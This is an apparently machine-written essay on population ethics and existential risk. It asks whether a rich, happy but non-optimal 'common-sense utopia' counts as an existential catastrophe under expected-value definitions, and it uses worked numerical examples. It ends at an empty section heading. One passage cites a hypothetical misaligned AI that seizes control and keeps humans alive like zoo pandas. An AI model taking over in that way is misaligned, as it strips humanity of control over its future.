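# Narrow-target views of value and whether ordinary futures count as existential catastrophes

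## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and how futures are given a value

An existential catastrophe is an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. Extinction is the clearest case, but philosophers also use the term for some outcomes in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that never ends. It is an open question how broadly the term should apply, because some philosophers now argue that only a small share of possible futures come close to the best humanity could achieve. If they are right, a future could be free, rich and happy and still lack most of the value it could have had.

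The standard test case is "common-sense utopia", from Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Few people would call this a disaster. Yet MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes that essay, suggests that the improvement from the present world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best futures we could feasibly achieve. This raises the question of whether permanently settling for common-sense utopia could be an existential catastrophe in the same sense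 as extinction.

### From extinction to lost expected value

On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition for its clarity but reject it because of cases like the following. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves nobody any chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. The definition counts the eruption as the existential catastrophe, but most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime took power, because after that some event was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

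Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the extinction definition also needs two changes. It should count only premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. It should also not treat humanity as extinct if our descendants are no longer *Homo sapiens* but are still intelligent and sentient. These changes are sensible, but they do not solve the problem of the totalitarian regime.

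A wider definition had been in use for some years. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) counts as existential any risk that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The later and better-known wording, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), covers the premature extinction of that life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition correctly places the catastrophe in the story at the regime's seizure of power.

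Bostrom always meant the definition to include some futures in which humanity survives. His 2002 classification has a category of "shrieks", in which some advanced form of civilisation arises but occupies only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. It also has "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts irrevocably to a point where the things we value either vanish or survive only to a minuscule degree of what it could have achieved. The 2013 paper instead has a class of "flawed realization", in which humanity attains something near the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". These categories leave it unclear whether common-sense utopia counts as an existential catastrophe. Nobody would describe its hundred billion delighted people as dismal, but if the best futures are vastly better, their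 world may well realise only a minuscule degree of what was achievable.

A small change to their story led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to look for another definition. A totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but this time there is a slight chance that humanity will some day escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent the hopeless one. But if we call it an existential catastrophe and humanity then escapes and recovers, we have to admit that the loss of potential was never permanent. They think the problem arises because potential is a matter of degree, and the takeover reduces it without eliminating it.

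Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of a flourishing future, worth 100 units, and a 20 per cent chance of early extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Now suppose that the regime takes over, and the chance of a flourishing future falls to 1 per cent (the figure Greaves uses in her version of the case). If all other outcomes are worth roughly nothing, expected value drops from 80 to about 1, a loss of almost 99 per cent. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe, whatever happens later. If the regime then closes off the last route of escape, expected value falls from about 1 to about 0. Cotton-Barratt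 and Ord accept that this would be a second existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the remaining expected value.

If the rebels win instead and the old prospects return, expected value rises from 1 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing a word from Tolkien, and define it as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They suggest the origin of life as a past example. The concept also helps with the awkward case above, in which a takeover is followed by an escape. We can now say that the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened and that a later gain made up for it.

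The expected-value definition compares the prospects after an event with the prospects before it. Whether a society suffers an existential catastrophe by settling for common-sense utopia therefore depends on how good its prospects were until then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that Bostrom's definition instead compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so merely failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe.

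Greaves doubts that "potential" offers a real alternative to expected value, and her argument seems right. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape does not reduce it at all. Hardly anything would, since even after extinction a very unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity exactly. Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But that assumption rules out permanent dictatorship, which is frightening because people would not act as well as they can. To handle the escape case, potential has to vary with the probabilities, and it is then the same as expected value.

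Greaves also makes the wording more precise. Her version concerns the expected value *of the future of humanity*, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes the joys of distant aliens, which don't depend on our survival. She deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague, though she thinks 90 per cent is a suitable reading and 50 per cent is also reasonable. The choice between them doesn't matter for extinction or tyranny, which would destroy nearly all of the value, but it could determine whether common-sense utopia counts as an existential catastrophe.

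Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ in which probabilities they use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, and adds that the event should cause the loss rather than merely reveal it. For example, a dictatorship might secretly make itself permanent while the population still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. When people find out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery did not do the damage, and Greaves would rather not count it as the catastrophe. Similarly, if a society learns that it settled long ago for much less than it could have had, the loss occurred when it settled.

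The expected-value definition omits Bostrom's condition of permanence. Greaves illustrates this with an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, although humanity's later prospects are intact. One can restore the condition to exclude such cases. Doing so makes little difference to common-sense utopia, where the worry is lock-in, meaning entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A society that enjoys common-sense utopia for a few centuries and then moves on to something better has lost comparatively little.

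### Measuring value by gambles

To apply the expected-value definition, we need numbers for the value of outcomes, and the 100 units above were arbitrary. In ordinary speech, it isn't clear what it means to say that common-sense utopia is half as good as the best future, or a millionth as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill define such comparisons using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is exactly as good as the lesser future for certain. If the gamble is better than the certainty, the better future is more than twice as good.

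The scale has two fixed points. Extinction, which here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has value 0. The best feasible future has value 1. To place any other future F between them, we look for the probability *q* at which the following are equally good:

- F for certain;
- a chance *q* of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise.

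The expected value of the gamble is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*, so the value of F is *q*. Someone who judges common-sense utopia to be exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future gives it a value of 0.8, while someone who thinks a one-in-ten-thousand chance would be just as good gives it 0.0001. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. Because extinction has a value of 0, a future's value on this scale is also its value in Greaves's sense, the amount that would be lost if humanity disappeared.

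The method rests on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which assumes that judgements of better and worse meet four conditions. First, any two prospects are comparable. Second, if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Third, if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. Fourth, mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Judgements that meet these conditions fit a numerical scale on which the better prospect always has the higher expected value. Fixing two points makes the scale unique, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a temperature scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that some reasonable moral views break these conditions, especially the first, and it is open to doubt whether gambles are a good measure of value. But the conditions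 do not presuppose that one ought always to bring about the best outcome. They also do not presuppose objective moral facts, since, as MacAskill notes, an anti-realist can read "the correct view" as the preferences one would have after ideal reflection.

The "best feasible" future is the one humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. It has a value of 1, which is a demanding benchmark but not the maximum, since there is a one in ten thousand chance of a better future. These probabilities are the ones that would be assigned by an observer who knows far more than we do but still can't predict the outcome of chaotic processes. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold the benchmark fixed, because otherwise anything that improved every possible future would also raise the benchmark, and we could never get closer to it. But each moral view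 has its own benchmark. The best feasible future for someone who values untouched wilderness may look nothing like the best for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible.

Two thresholds divide the scale. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to crossing these thresholds, so a move from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as a move from 0.45 to 0.55. The thresholds are useful because they make vague claims definite. For example, a future that is wonderful by any ordinary standard but falls short of mostly-great has a value below 0.5. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is better than getting the wonderful future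 for certain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but they argue that many wonderful futures do have values that low. They also distinguish what people should hope for from what they are permitted to do. Someone can think the gamble is the better prospect and still believe it would be very wrong to impose such a risk on other people.

### Fussy and easygoing views

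People who agree on every fact about common-sense utopia can still value it very differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "easygoing liberalism", whose adherents care that people get to live the lives they want and care little which lives those are. For them, abundance and freedom are more or less enough, so common-sense utopia is at least mostly-great. Someone who thinks value keeps growing with the size of civilisation will rate it far lower, because a hundred billion people is very few compared with the number a galaxy could support.

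A view of value is easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best on it, and fussy if few do. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose testing a view by asking how likely a mostly-great future is if humanity survives and nobody pushes harder than people do today for the best outcome as such. Pushing for the best outcome as such means pursuing whatever turns out to be best, rather than some particular thing one happens to want. If the probability is very low, say under 1 per cent, the view is fussy and the target is narrow. The higher the probability, the more easygoing the view.

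The second assumption may well understate how hard people will push in reality. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain it by comparing humanity to a ship bound for an uninhabited island. Whether the ship arrives depends on the island's size and position and on how well the crew can navigate, but the test is meant to measure only the island. If it allowed for a society that worked out what was best and pursued it, even a tiny island might seem easy to reach, and we would learn nothing about its size.

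Under this test, whether a view is fussy depends partly on which futures are likely. Even a view with modest demands, such as liberty and plenty alone, would be fussy if most of the likely futures were tyrannies. Calling a view fussy is therefore not a criticism of the temperament of the person who holds it.

The rest of the argument uses two quantities, *v* and *p*. An ordinary future is one in which humanity survives and lives tolerably or well without reaching a near-best future. The usual example is common-sense utopia. Let *v* be the value of an ordinary future as a share of the best. Using a single figure is a simplification, because ordinary futures vary. Let *p* be the chance that a surviving society reaches a near-best future. Unlike the test for fussiness, *p* includes everything that might lead a society there, including deliberate effort by people who want the best outcome as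 such, and it uses the 90 per cent threshold instead of the 50 per cent one.

The values of *v* and *p* can vary independently. If *v* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.9, ordinary futures are poor compared with the best, but a surviving society will probably do much better than an ordinary future. If *v* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.05, society will almost certainly miss the best future but lose little by missing it. Whether settling for common-sense utopia is a catastrophe, and how much could be gained by aiming higher, depends on both values.

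## When an expected-value definition calls an ordinary future a catastrophe

On the expected-value definition, whether a world is an existential catastrophe depends on how much expected value a society loses by permanently entering it. A world can therefore fall far short of the best without being an existential catastrophe.

### What a society loses by settling

Suppose a society no longer faces any risk of extinction and has only two possible kinds of future. With probability *p* it will reach a near-best future, whose value we can round up to 1. Otherwise it will have an ordinary future, with value *v*. The expected value of its future is *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

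Now the society locks in the ordinary future, which makes its future worth *v* for certain. The loss is the difference:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*v* − *v* = *p*(1 − *v*)

In words, the society has given up a chance *p* of gaining the difference between the best future and an ordinary one. Dividing by the expected value it had before gives the share that it loses:

share lost = *p*(1 − *v*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*)

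Suppose the society has a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future (*p* = 0.1) and an ordinary future is worth a hundredth of the best (*v* = 0.01). Expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 before the society settles and 0.01 afterwards, a loss of 91 per cent. Settling therefore counts as an existential catastrophe even if "a large fraction" means 90 per cent, the stricter of the two readings that Greaves allows.

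Someone with an easygoing view might put *v* at 0.8 instead. With the same *p*, expected value is 0.82 before the society settles and 0.8 afterwards. The loss is about 2 per cent, too small to count as a catastrophe on any reading.

The third case goes back to *v* = 0.01 but lowers *p* to one in a thousand. Expected value starts at 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011, and falls to 0.01, a loss of 9 per cent. This society enters the same world as the society in the first case, a world only a hundredth as good as the best. But nearly all of its expected value came from ordinary futures, so it loses little by making one of them permanent. Settling is therefore a catastrophe only when a low *v* is combined with a real prospect of something better.

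By settling for an ordinary future, the society loses more than half of its expected value only if *v*, the value of that future, is below *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the chance of a near-best one. When *p* is small, this limit is almost equal to *p*, so the loss exceeds half roughly when *v* is less than *p*. For the loss to exceed 90 per cent, *v* must be below *p*/(9 + *p*), or roughly a ninth of *p*. The first case only just qualifies, with a *v* of 0.01 against a limit of 0.011. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, *p*/(1 + *p*) cannot exceed one half. Anyone who thinks that common-sense utopia is mostly-great can therefore ignore the probabilities, because locking in a future with at least half the value of the best never loses more than half of expected value.

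On the fussiest views, even a very small chance of the best future matters. If an ordinary future is worth only a millionth of the best, settling for it destroys 99.9 per cent of expected value even when *p* is one in a thousand. Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, an essay on futures that avoid disaster but never realise humanity's potential, uses more extreme numbers. He supposes for illustration that extinction, staying on Earth for ever and populating the galaxy are equally likely, and that populating the galaxy is worth about a trillion times as much as staying on Earth. Given survival, *p* is then one half and *v* is about a trillionth. A society that permanently confined itself to Earth would keep about two trillionths of its expected value.

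The formula assumes that the risk of extinction is over. If some risk remains, settling may reduce it, which changes the comparison. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and settling removes it. In the first case, expected value before settling is 0.8 × 0.109 = 0.087, and settling still reduces it by 89 per cent. But settling raises expected value from 0.656 to 0.8 in the second case, and from 0.0088 to 0.01 in the third.

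Greaves also considers a definition based on actual value, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On this definition, her totalitarian takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape is a catastrophe with a probability of around 99 per cent. Settling in the first case is a catastrophe only if the society would otherwise have gone on to a near-best future, which had a 10 per cent chance of happening. Otherwise it would have ended up in an ordinary future anyway, and settling lost nothing. The takeover and the settlement destroy similar shares of expected value, but the takeover removes a future that people had good reason to expect, while settling removes a small chance of a far better one. Some of the reluctance to call settling a catastrophe may come from this difference. If so, that part of the reluctance should disappear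 when *p* is high.

### Losses that come in small steps

In these cases the society settles all at once, but a society could also reach the same place gradually. Suppose the society in the first case passes ten turning points over several centuries, and its expected value falls by about 21 per cent at each one. Ten such falls leave about 9 per cent of the original amount, so expected value goes from 0.109 to 0.01, as before. But no single step reduces expected value by close to half. The first lowers the chance of a near-best future from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent, which few people would notice.

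Such a sequence can be the most likely history of a society whose probabilities are accurate. Accurate probabilities cannot be bound to fall, because a certain fall would already have lowered them, so each turning point must also hold some chance of good news. We can model each one as an opportunity to get onto the near-best path for certain. The first has about a 2.5 per cent chance of success, and the later ones have less. The chance of missing all ten is then 90 per cent, which is the same 1 − *p* that the society started with. If the society misses them all, it drifts into an ordinary future and has lost 91 per cent of its expected value, although nothing that happened along the way was an existential catastrophe.

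If a single decision had determined its future, the same society would have had a 90 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the loss happens all at once or in smaller steps.

Greaves offers one version of the definition that can handle drift. It uses objective chances and compares two times: an existential catastrophe occurs between them if expected value at the later time is lower by a large fraction of its earlier level. The drift counts if we compare the beginning and end of the ten steps. However, she prefers the version based on evidence, partly because it is hard to say which of many levels of description should supply the chances. On that version, the drift counts only if we treat all of it as one event. This would not be odd, since historians treat the decline of Rome as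 one event although it took centuries. But Greaves notes that it is natural, though not compulsory, to have a fairly demanding notion of an event, on which not just any set of possibilities qualifies. Someone with such a notion will deny that ten loosely connected missed opportunities make up an event.

In practice, it may not matter what we call the drift, as long as we notice it. A society that guarded only against single large losses would let all ten steps pass.

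### Comparing the outcome with the best

Bostrom's definition seems to avoid both complications if, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord read it, it compares us with the most optimistic outcome we could reach. On this reading, it doesn't matter how likely a near-best future was, so the societies in the first and third cases both suffer a catastrophe. It also doesn't matter whether a society settled in one step or ten.

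The drawback is that a catastrophe no longer has to be an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to think in terms of events than non-events, and give the example of a planet where life might have arisen but never did. It would be strange to say that an existential catastrophe lasted for the billions of years the planet stayed lifeless, and clearer to say that something very good failed to happen. Dickens similarly observes that a disappointing future does not occur at any particular time, because it consists in humanity never realising its potential. He finds that this makes it awkward to assign such a future a probability per century.

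The same reading can also leave a forecast with no separate category for disappointing futures. Dickens infers from the estimates in *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, that Ord assigns about equal probability to existential catastrophe and fulfilled potential, with nothing in between. Dickens says this could be true by definition, if "existential catastrophe" means that humanity fails to realise its potential. But then peaceful, happy worlds may account for a large share of a 50 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and a reader who pictures pandemics and tyrannies will misunderstand the number.

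Greaves holds that a workable notion of potential is just expected value. One of the readings she rejects defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. This reading is still worth applying to ordinary futures, because it seems to fit the idea that a complacent society has wasted its chances. Suppose the society in the third case has only a one in a thousand chance of a near-best future because hardly anybody will try for one, and that with the best possible conduct the chance would be one in two. Its potential is then 0.505. If settling reduces that to 0.01, the society loses 98 per cent of its potential but only 9 per cent of its expected value.

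Greaves's objection about permanent dictatorship applies here too. If a society stays in common-sense utopia because its citizens are content, the best possible course includes their changing their minds, so on this measure their potential has not fallen. Only a lock-in that nobody could undo, however well they behaved, would reduce it. The reading therefore fails in the case of complacency, where it had looked promising.

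### When reaching the near-best path is the surprise

We can also describe the third case as an existential eucatastrophe, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's mirror concept to existential catastrophe. To count as one, in Greaves's wording, the gain must be comparable to or greater than the expected value that already existed. If the society in the first case gets onto a path certain to lead to a near-best future, its expected value increases about ninefold, from 0.109 to 1. The table compares this with the other cases and adds a society with a low *v* but a 90 per cent chance of reaching a near-best future.

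| Chance of a near-best future (*p*) | Value of an ordinary future (*v*) | Expected value beforehand | Share lost by settling | Factor gained by reaching the near-best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 91% | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.901 | 99% | 1.1 |

Greaves explains this pattern with an abstract model in which the future is far better if some proposition S is true than if it is false, and far better if S is false than if humanity goes extinct. If the probability of S is not close to 0 or 1, then S will generally be a eucatastrophe and not-S a catastrophe, as in the first row. In that case, work that makes S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases "existential hope", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's name for the chance of a eucatastrophe. If S was almost certain, not-S is a catastrophe, but S is roughly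 what everyone expected, as in the last row. If S was very unlikely, S is a eucatastrophe, but not-S is roughly what everyone expected, as in the third row. The model doesn't cover the second row, because an ordinary future there is not far worse than the best.

Her condition is that S should not be "very close to 0", but how close is too close depends on *v*. A chance of one in a thousand was too small to make settling a catastrophe when *v* was a hundredth, but it was large enough when *v* was a millionth.

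Whether success counts as a eucatastrophe and failure as a catastrophe may also depend on what qualifies as an event. In Greaves's example, the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is clearly an event and might be a eucatastrophe. Humanity's never founding one is not an event, so one might decline to call it a catastrophe. But an event that made settlement much less likely, such as an unbreakable treaty against it, could still be a catastrophe.

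"Eucatastrophe" seems a better term than "catastrophe" for people who think a near-best future was always improbable. They can say that humanity will probably miss an immense opportunity without saying that a disaster will take it away.

### Objections to the word

Many people will resist the definition's answer even where the arithmetic is clear. William Kiely came to resist it over two comments on Dickens's essay in December 2021. He set the value of one year's experience for the billion happiest people of 2020 at a billion units, and proposed to call a future astronomically good if it is worth more than 10³⁰ units. He pointed out that many such futures would still have less than 1 per cent of the value of an optimal one. In his first comment he was willing to call these futures existentially catastrophic if humanity was locked into them. Seventeen minutes later he had changed his mind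 about the wording. He now wanted to use "existential catastrophe" so that no future that intuitively seems astronomically good could involve one, however small a fraction of the optimum it achieved. He felt it was wrong to say that a catastrophe had occurred before all the good things happened.

Taken literally, Kiely's threshold of 10³⁰ units would not keep common-sense utopia from counting as an existential catastrophe. On his scale, a year in the life of a very happy person is worth one unit, so a hundred billion such people would produce 10²⁰ units in a billion years. To reach 10³⁰ in that time, they would have to be ten billion times as happy as the happiest people of 2020. But the feeling behind his proposal does not depend on the threshold, and most people would surely feel the same way about common-sense utopia.

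A commenter who posts as MichaelStJules replied that if the verdict feels wrong, that is probably a reason to doubt the moral theory behind it, in this case total utilitarianism combined with maximising expected value. On that theory, the step from an astronomically good future to the best realistic one may be far bigger than the step from extinction to the astronomically good future. He argued that for someone who really believes this, the word "catastrophe" conveys what is at stake. This is a fair challenge to Kiely, but it does not settle how to use the word. One can accept that the step to the best realistic future is bigger and still want "catastrophe" to indicate something about what life is like afterwards.

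In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse warns of a "missing mood" in expressing a future's value as a fraction of the best. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer that a future with a minute fraction of the best feasible value is barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, yet its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

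Suppose, by analogy, that you hold a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning £1,000,000, and that you will receive £10,000 if it does not win. The ticket is worth £109,000 in expectation. If somebody forces you to take the £10,000 instead, you lose 91 per cent of that expected value, the same proportion as in the first case. That is a heavy loss, but you are still £10,000 better off than if you had never had the ticket. Both descriptions are true, so you can complain about the loss without playing down the value of the £10,000.

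Greaves suggests that on a definition based on evidence, whether something is an existential catastrophe may depend on when we assess it. Once everyone knows about a lock-in, their probabilities already reflect it, so it can't reduce expected value any further. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia could therefore say that their ancestors' decision was a catastrophe, given what those ancestors knew when they made it, without having to say that they live in one themselves.

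zsp, a commenter on Dickens's essay, would definitely classify disappointing futures as existential catastrophes because they involve the loss of our potential, though zsp expects these "pretty good" futures to be excellent by ordinary human standards. Another commenter, Linch, considers a definition on which an "existential win" requires more than 1 per cent of the value of the best possible utopia, judged by his own considered values. He can see an intuitive case for putting the chance of a win below 1 per cent, even if humanity solves AI alignment and large-scale coordination. Existential risk would then exceed 99 per cent. Linch remarks that few people seem to believe this, and suspects that he is missing some steps.

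On the expected-value definition, a 99 per cent chance of missing a target is not automatically a 99 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, partly because the definition concerns events, while Linch's figure counts every outcome below a fixed bar. If near-best futures had a 0.5 per cent chance and all others were worth 0.5 per cent of the best, most outcomes would fall below his bar, but locking one of them in would destroy only about half of the society's expected value. If the society drifted there gradually, there might be no catastrophic event at all.

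Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of the expected-value definition, takes a position nearly opposite to Kiely's. He gives it in an Effective Altruism Forum comment responding to *Against Maxipok*, an essay from Forethought, the research organisation behind the *Better Futures* series. The essay criticises "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt considers things we could lock in that would predictably affect the total value of civilisation over the long term and move us away from the best outcomes. His intuition is that most of them would confine us to worlds less than 10 per cent as good as the worlds without any such lock-in. If so, they would be existential catastrophes in their own right, whether or not life in those worlds was pleasant.

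Cotton-Barratt compares the lock-in with how things would go without it, so we can put his claim in terms of *p* and *v*. For the lock-in to leave less than 10 per cent of the value, *v* must be below *p*/(9 + *p*). If the chance of a near-best future is one half, an ordinary future has to be worth less than about 5 per cent of the best. If the chance is 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. His claim therefore suits someone who is fussy about value and fairly hopeful about what an unconstrained civilisation would do, but it should seem much less plausible to someone who thinks there is almost no chance of a near-best future.

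Cotton-Barratt says he has intuitive sympathy for the claim, and he stresses the word "most". He acknowledges one kind of exception, in which a civilisation that will do good things with the universe has to share it equally with one that will not. This would leave about half of the value and, as we saw, locking in half the value of the best possible future never destroys more than half of the expected value.

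### "Near zero" and common-sense utopia

Forethought's own use of the term has a related difficulty. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the longer article that *Against Maxipok* summarises, quotes Bostrom's definition and then illustrates it with catastrophes in which humans survive. In one, a misaligned artificial intelligence takes control and creates a future of near-zero value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive as we keep giant pandas. The article later describes the view that futures cluster at either near-zero or very high value, and it equates the near-zero cluster with existential catastrophe.

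Common-sense utopia may also have near-zero value on a linear view, where attainable value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well. Its hundred billion happy people may be worth very little compared with the best future. Moorhouse calls a future of this kind a "near-zero world", while insisting that the good in it is real. If near-zero value makes a future an existential catastrophe, then someone with a linear view has to count common-sense utopia as one, along with the panda reserve.

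*Beyond Existential Risk* says that common-sense utopia appears, by the standards of common-sense morality, to have at least a significant fraction of the best possible value. It supports this with the intuition that no future could be so good that we should prefer a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. But on the gamble scale, this intuition implies only that *v* is more than 0.001. If *v* is 0.002, which is consistent with the intuition, and *p* is 0.1, settling for such a future would still destroy 98 per cent of expected value.

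The classification affects how *Beyond Existential Risk* divides up the benefit of an action. The article separates an action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, from its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing the value of the future if no existential catastrophe occurs. With *P* for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future given that we avoid it, the two parts are:

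- existential impact: the change in *P*, multiplied by the old *K*;
- trajectory impact: the new *P*, multiplied by the change in *K*.

The article measures value from a baseline in which catastrophe is certain. In a society where *v* is 0.01 and extinction is no longer a risk, an action might raise the chance of a near-best future from 0.1 to 0.2. If an ordinary future does not count as a catastrophe, *P* stays at 1 while *K* rises from 0.109 to 0.208, so the action has a trajectory impact of 0.099 and no existential impact. If an ordinary future does count, *P* rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A near-best future is worth 0.99 more than an ordinary one, so the action has an existential impact of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and no trajectory impact. The same benefit is therefore classed as reducing existential risk if an ordinary future counts as a catastrophe, and as the alternative that Forethought contrasts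 with reducing existential risk if it does not.

MacAskill has complained in a forum comment that "existential risk" blurs two different ways of affecting the future, and that people too easily confuse it with the risk of extinction. His own framework separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future given that we avoid one. This helps only if we can say what "near-worthless" means, and a linear view again raises the question of whether common-sense utopia counts.

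### What to do about the word

One response is to accept that settling for common-sense utopia is an existential catastrophe whenever it meets the expected-value definition. This is consistent and keeps the term tied to what is at stake. The main drawback is that it makes communication harder. Dickens notes that when people talk about reducing existential risk, they nearly always mean extinction or global disasters in the near future. He says that civilisation carrying on quietly on Earth for a few billion years until the sun expands might technically be an existential catastrophe, but he prefers a separate name for it, "disappointing future", because it is so far from the usual meaning. Kiely objects that this name is also misleading, since many of the futures it covers are so good that nobody would find them disappointing at first glance.

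A second suggestion is to measure from extinction, because common-sense utopia is so much better than extinction. This doesn't help, because the definition already measures from there. Greaves introduces an existential catastrophe as an event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. In the first case, extinction would reduce expected value by 0.109 and settling reduces it by 0.099, so settling is 91 per cent as bad as extinction. The two seem far apart only if we look at what remains and ignore what the society could have expected.

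We could instead measure from today's world, and call an event a catastrophe only if it leaves people worse off than they are now. Common-sense utopia would clearly not be a catastrophe by this standard. It would also be better than the future many people expect. In a survey that Stefan Schubert reports in a comment on Dickens's essay, participants thought that if humanity survived for a very long time, the world would be roughly as good as it is now. But under this standard, what counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on when we happen to live. A writer using it in 1300 would not have called it a catastrophe for the world to stay forever at the living standards of 1400, provided those were slightly higher than in 1300.

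It also fits badly with a case that Greaves wants the concept to cover, in which extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The survivors need not live badly, and much of the loss is that other people will never exist. Anyone who considers this an existential catastrophe because of the missing people cannot exempt common-sense utopia merely because its inhabitants are happy. On a linear view, its value is low for the same reason.

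The third suggestion is to keep the word for drastic losses. Raising the threshold will not separate the tyranny from common-sense utopia, even though Bostrom's definition already requires the destruction of potential to be drastic and Greaves leaves the size of the fraction open. In Greaves's example of the tyranny with a small chance of escape, the society loses almost 99 per cent of its expected value. If *p* is 0.1 and common-sense utopia is worth a ten-thousandth of the best future, settling for it destroys 99.9 per cent of expected value. Any threshold low enough to include the tyranny will also include common-sense utopia.

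To distinguish them, we would need a second condition about the state of the world after the event, such as that most people's lives are bad or that most people have lost their freedom. Greaves discusses narrowing a definition in this way, by adding descriptive terms that pick out the cases that matter most. A narrower definition is more informative about each case it covers, but it is more complicated and applies to fewer cases. A condition about the quality of people's lives would need an exception for extinction, which leaves no lives, and it would probably exclude the climate case.

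Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that it could help people who disagree about value discuss catastrophes. On the expected-value definition, an easygoing liberal and someone with a linear view could agree on every fact about a society's history and still disagree about whether it suffered an existential catastrophe. On a descriptive definition, they could agree that no catastrophe occurred and disagree about how much the society had lost. Greaves doubts that either definition is clearly better for discussion, because they would still disagree about value, just in answering a different question.

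The case for reserving the word is still stronger for ordinary futures than for her other examples. When someone calls a tyranny an existential catastrophe, the listener correctly infers that humanity has lost most of its prospects and that life will be grim. When someone calls common-sense utopia one, the listener would be wrong to infer that life will be grim, and may not infer the loss of prospects, because that loss depends on a contested value for *v* and an uncertain estimate of *p*. It is clearer to state the loss directly, give both numbers, and describe the kind of life that remains.

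## How a single moral mistake could cost most of a future's value

Easygoing liberals rate common-sense utopia highly because its people are rich, free and happy. *No Easy Eutopia* first argues that such a society could still contain a grave moral wrong that its inhabitants might never notice. The argument has three premises: past and present societies have contained grave wrongs that many of their members have not seen, abundance does not remove every such wrong, and a single uncorrected wrong can eliminate most of a future's value. The argument depends most on the last premise, which is also the hardest to support.

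### Wrongs that people did not see

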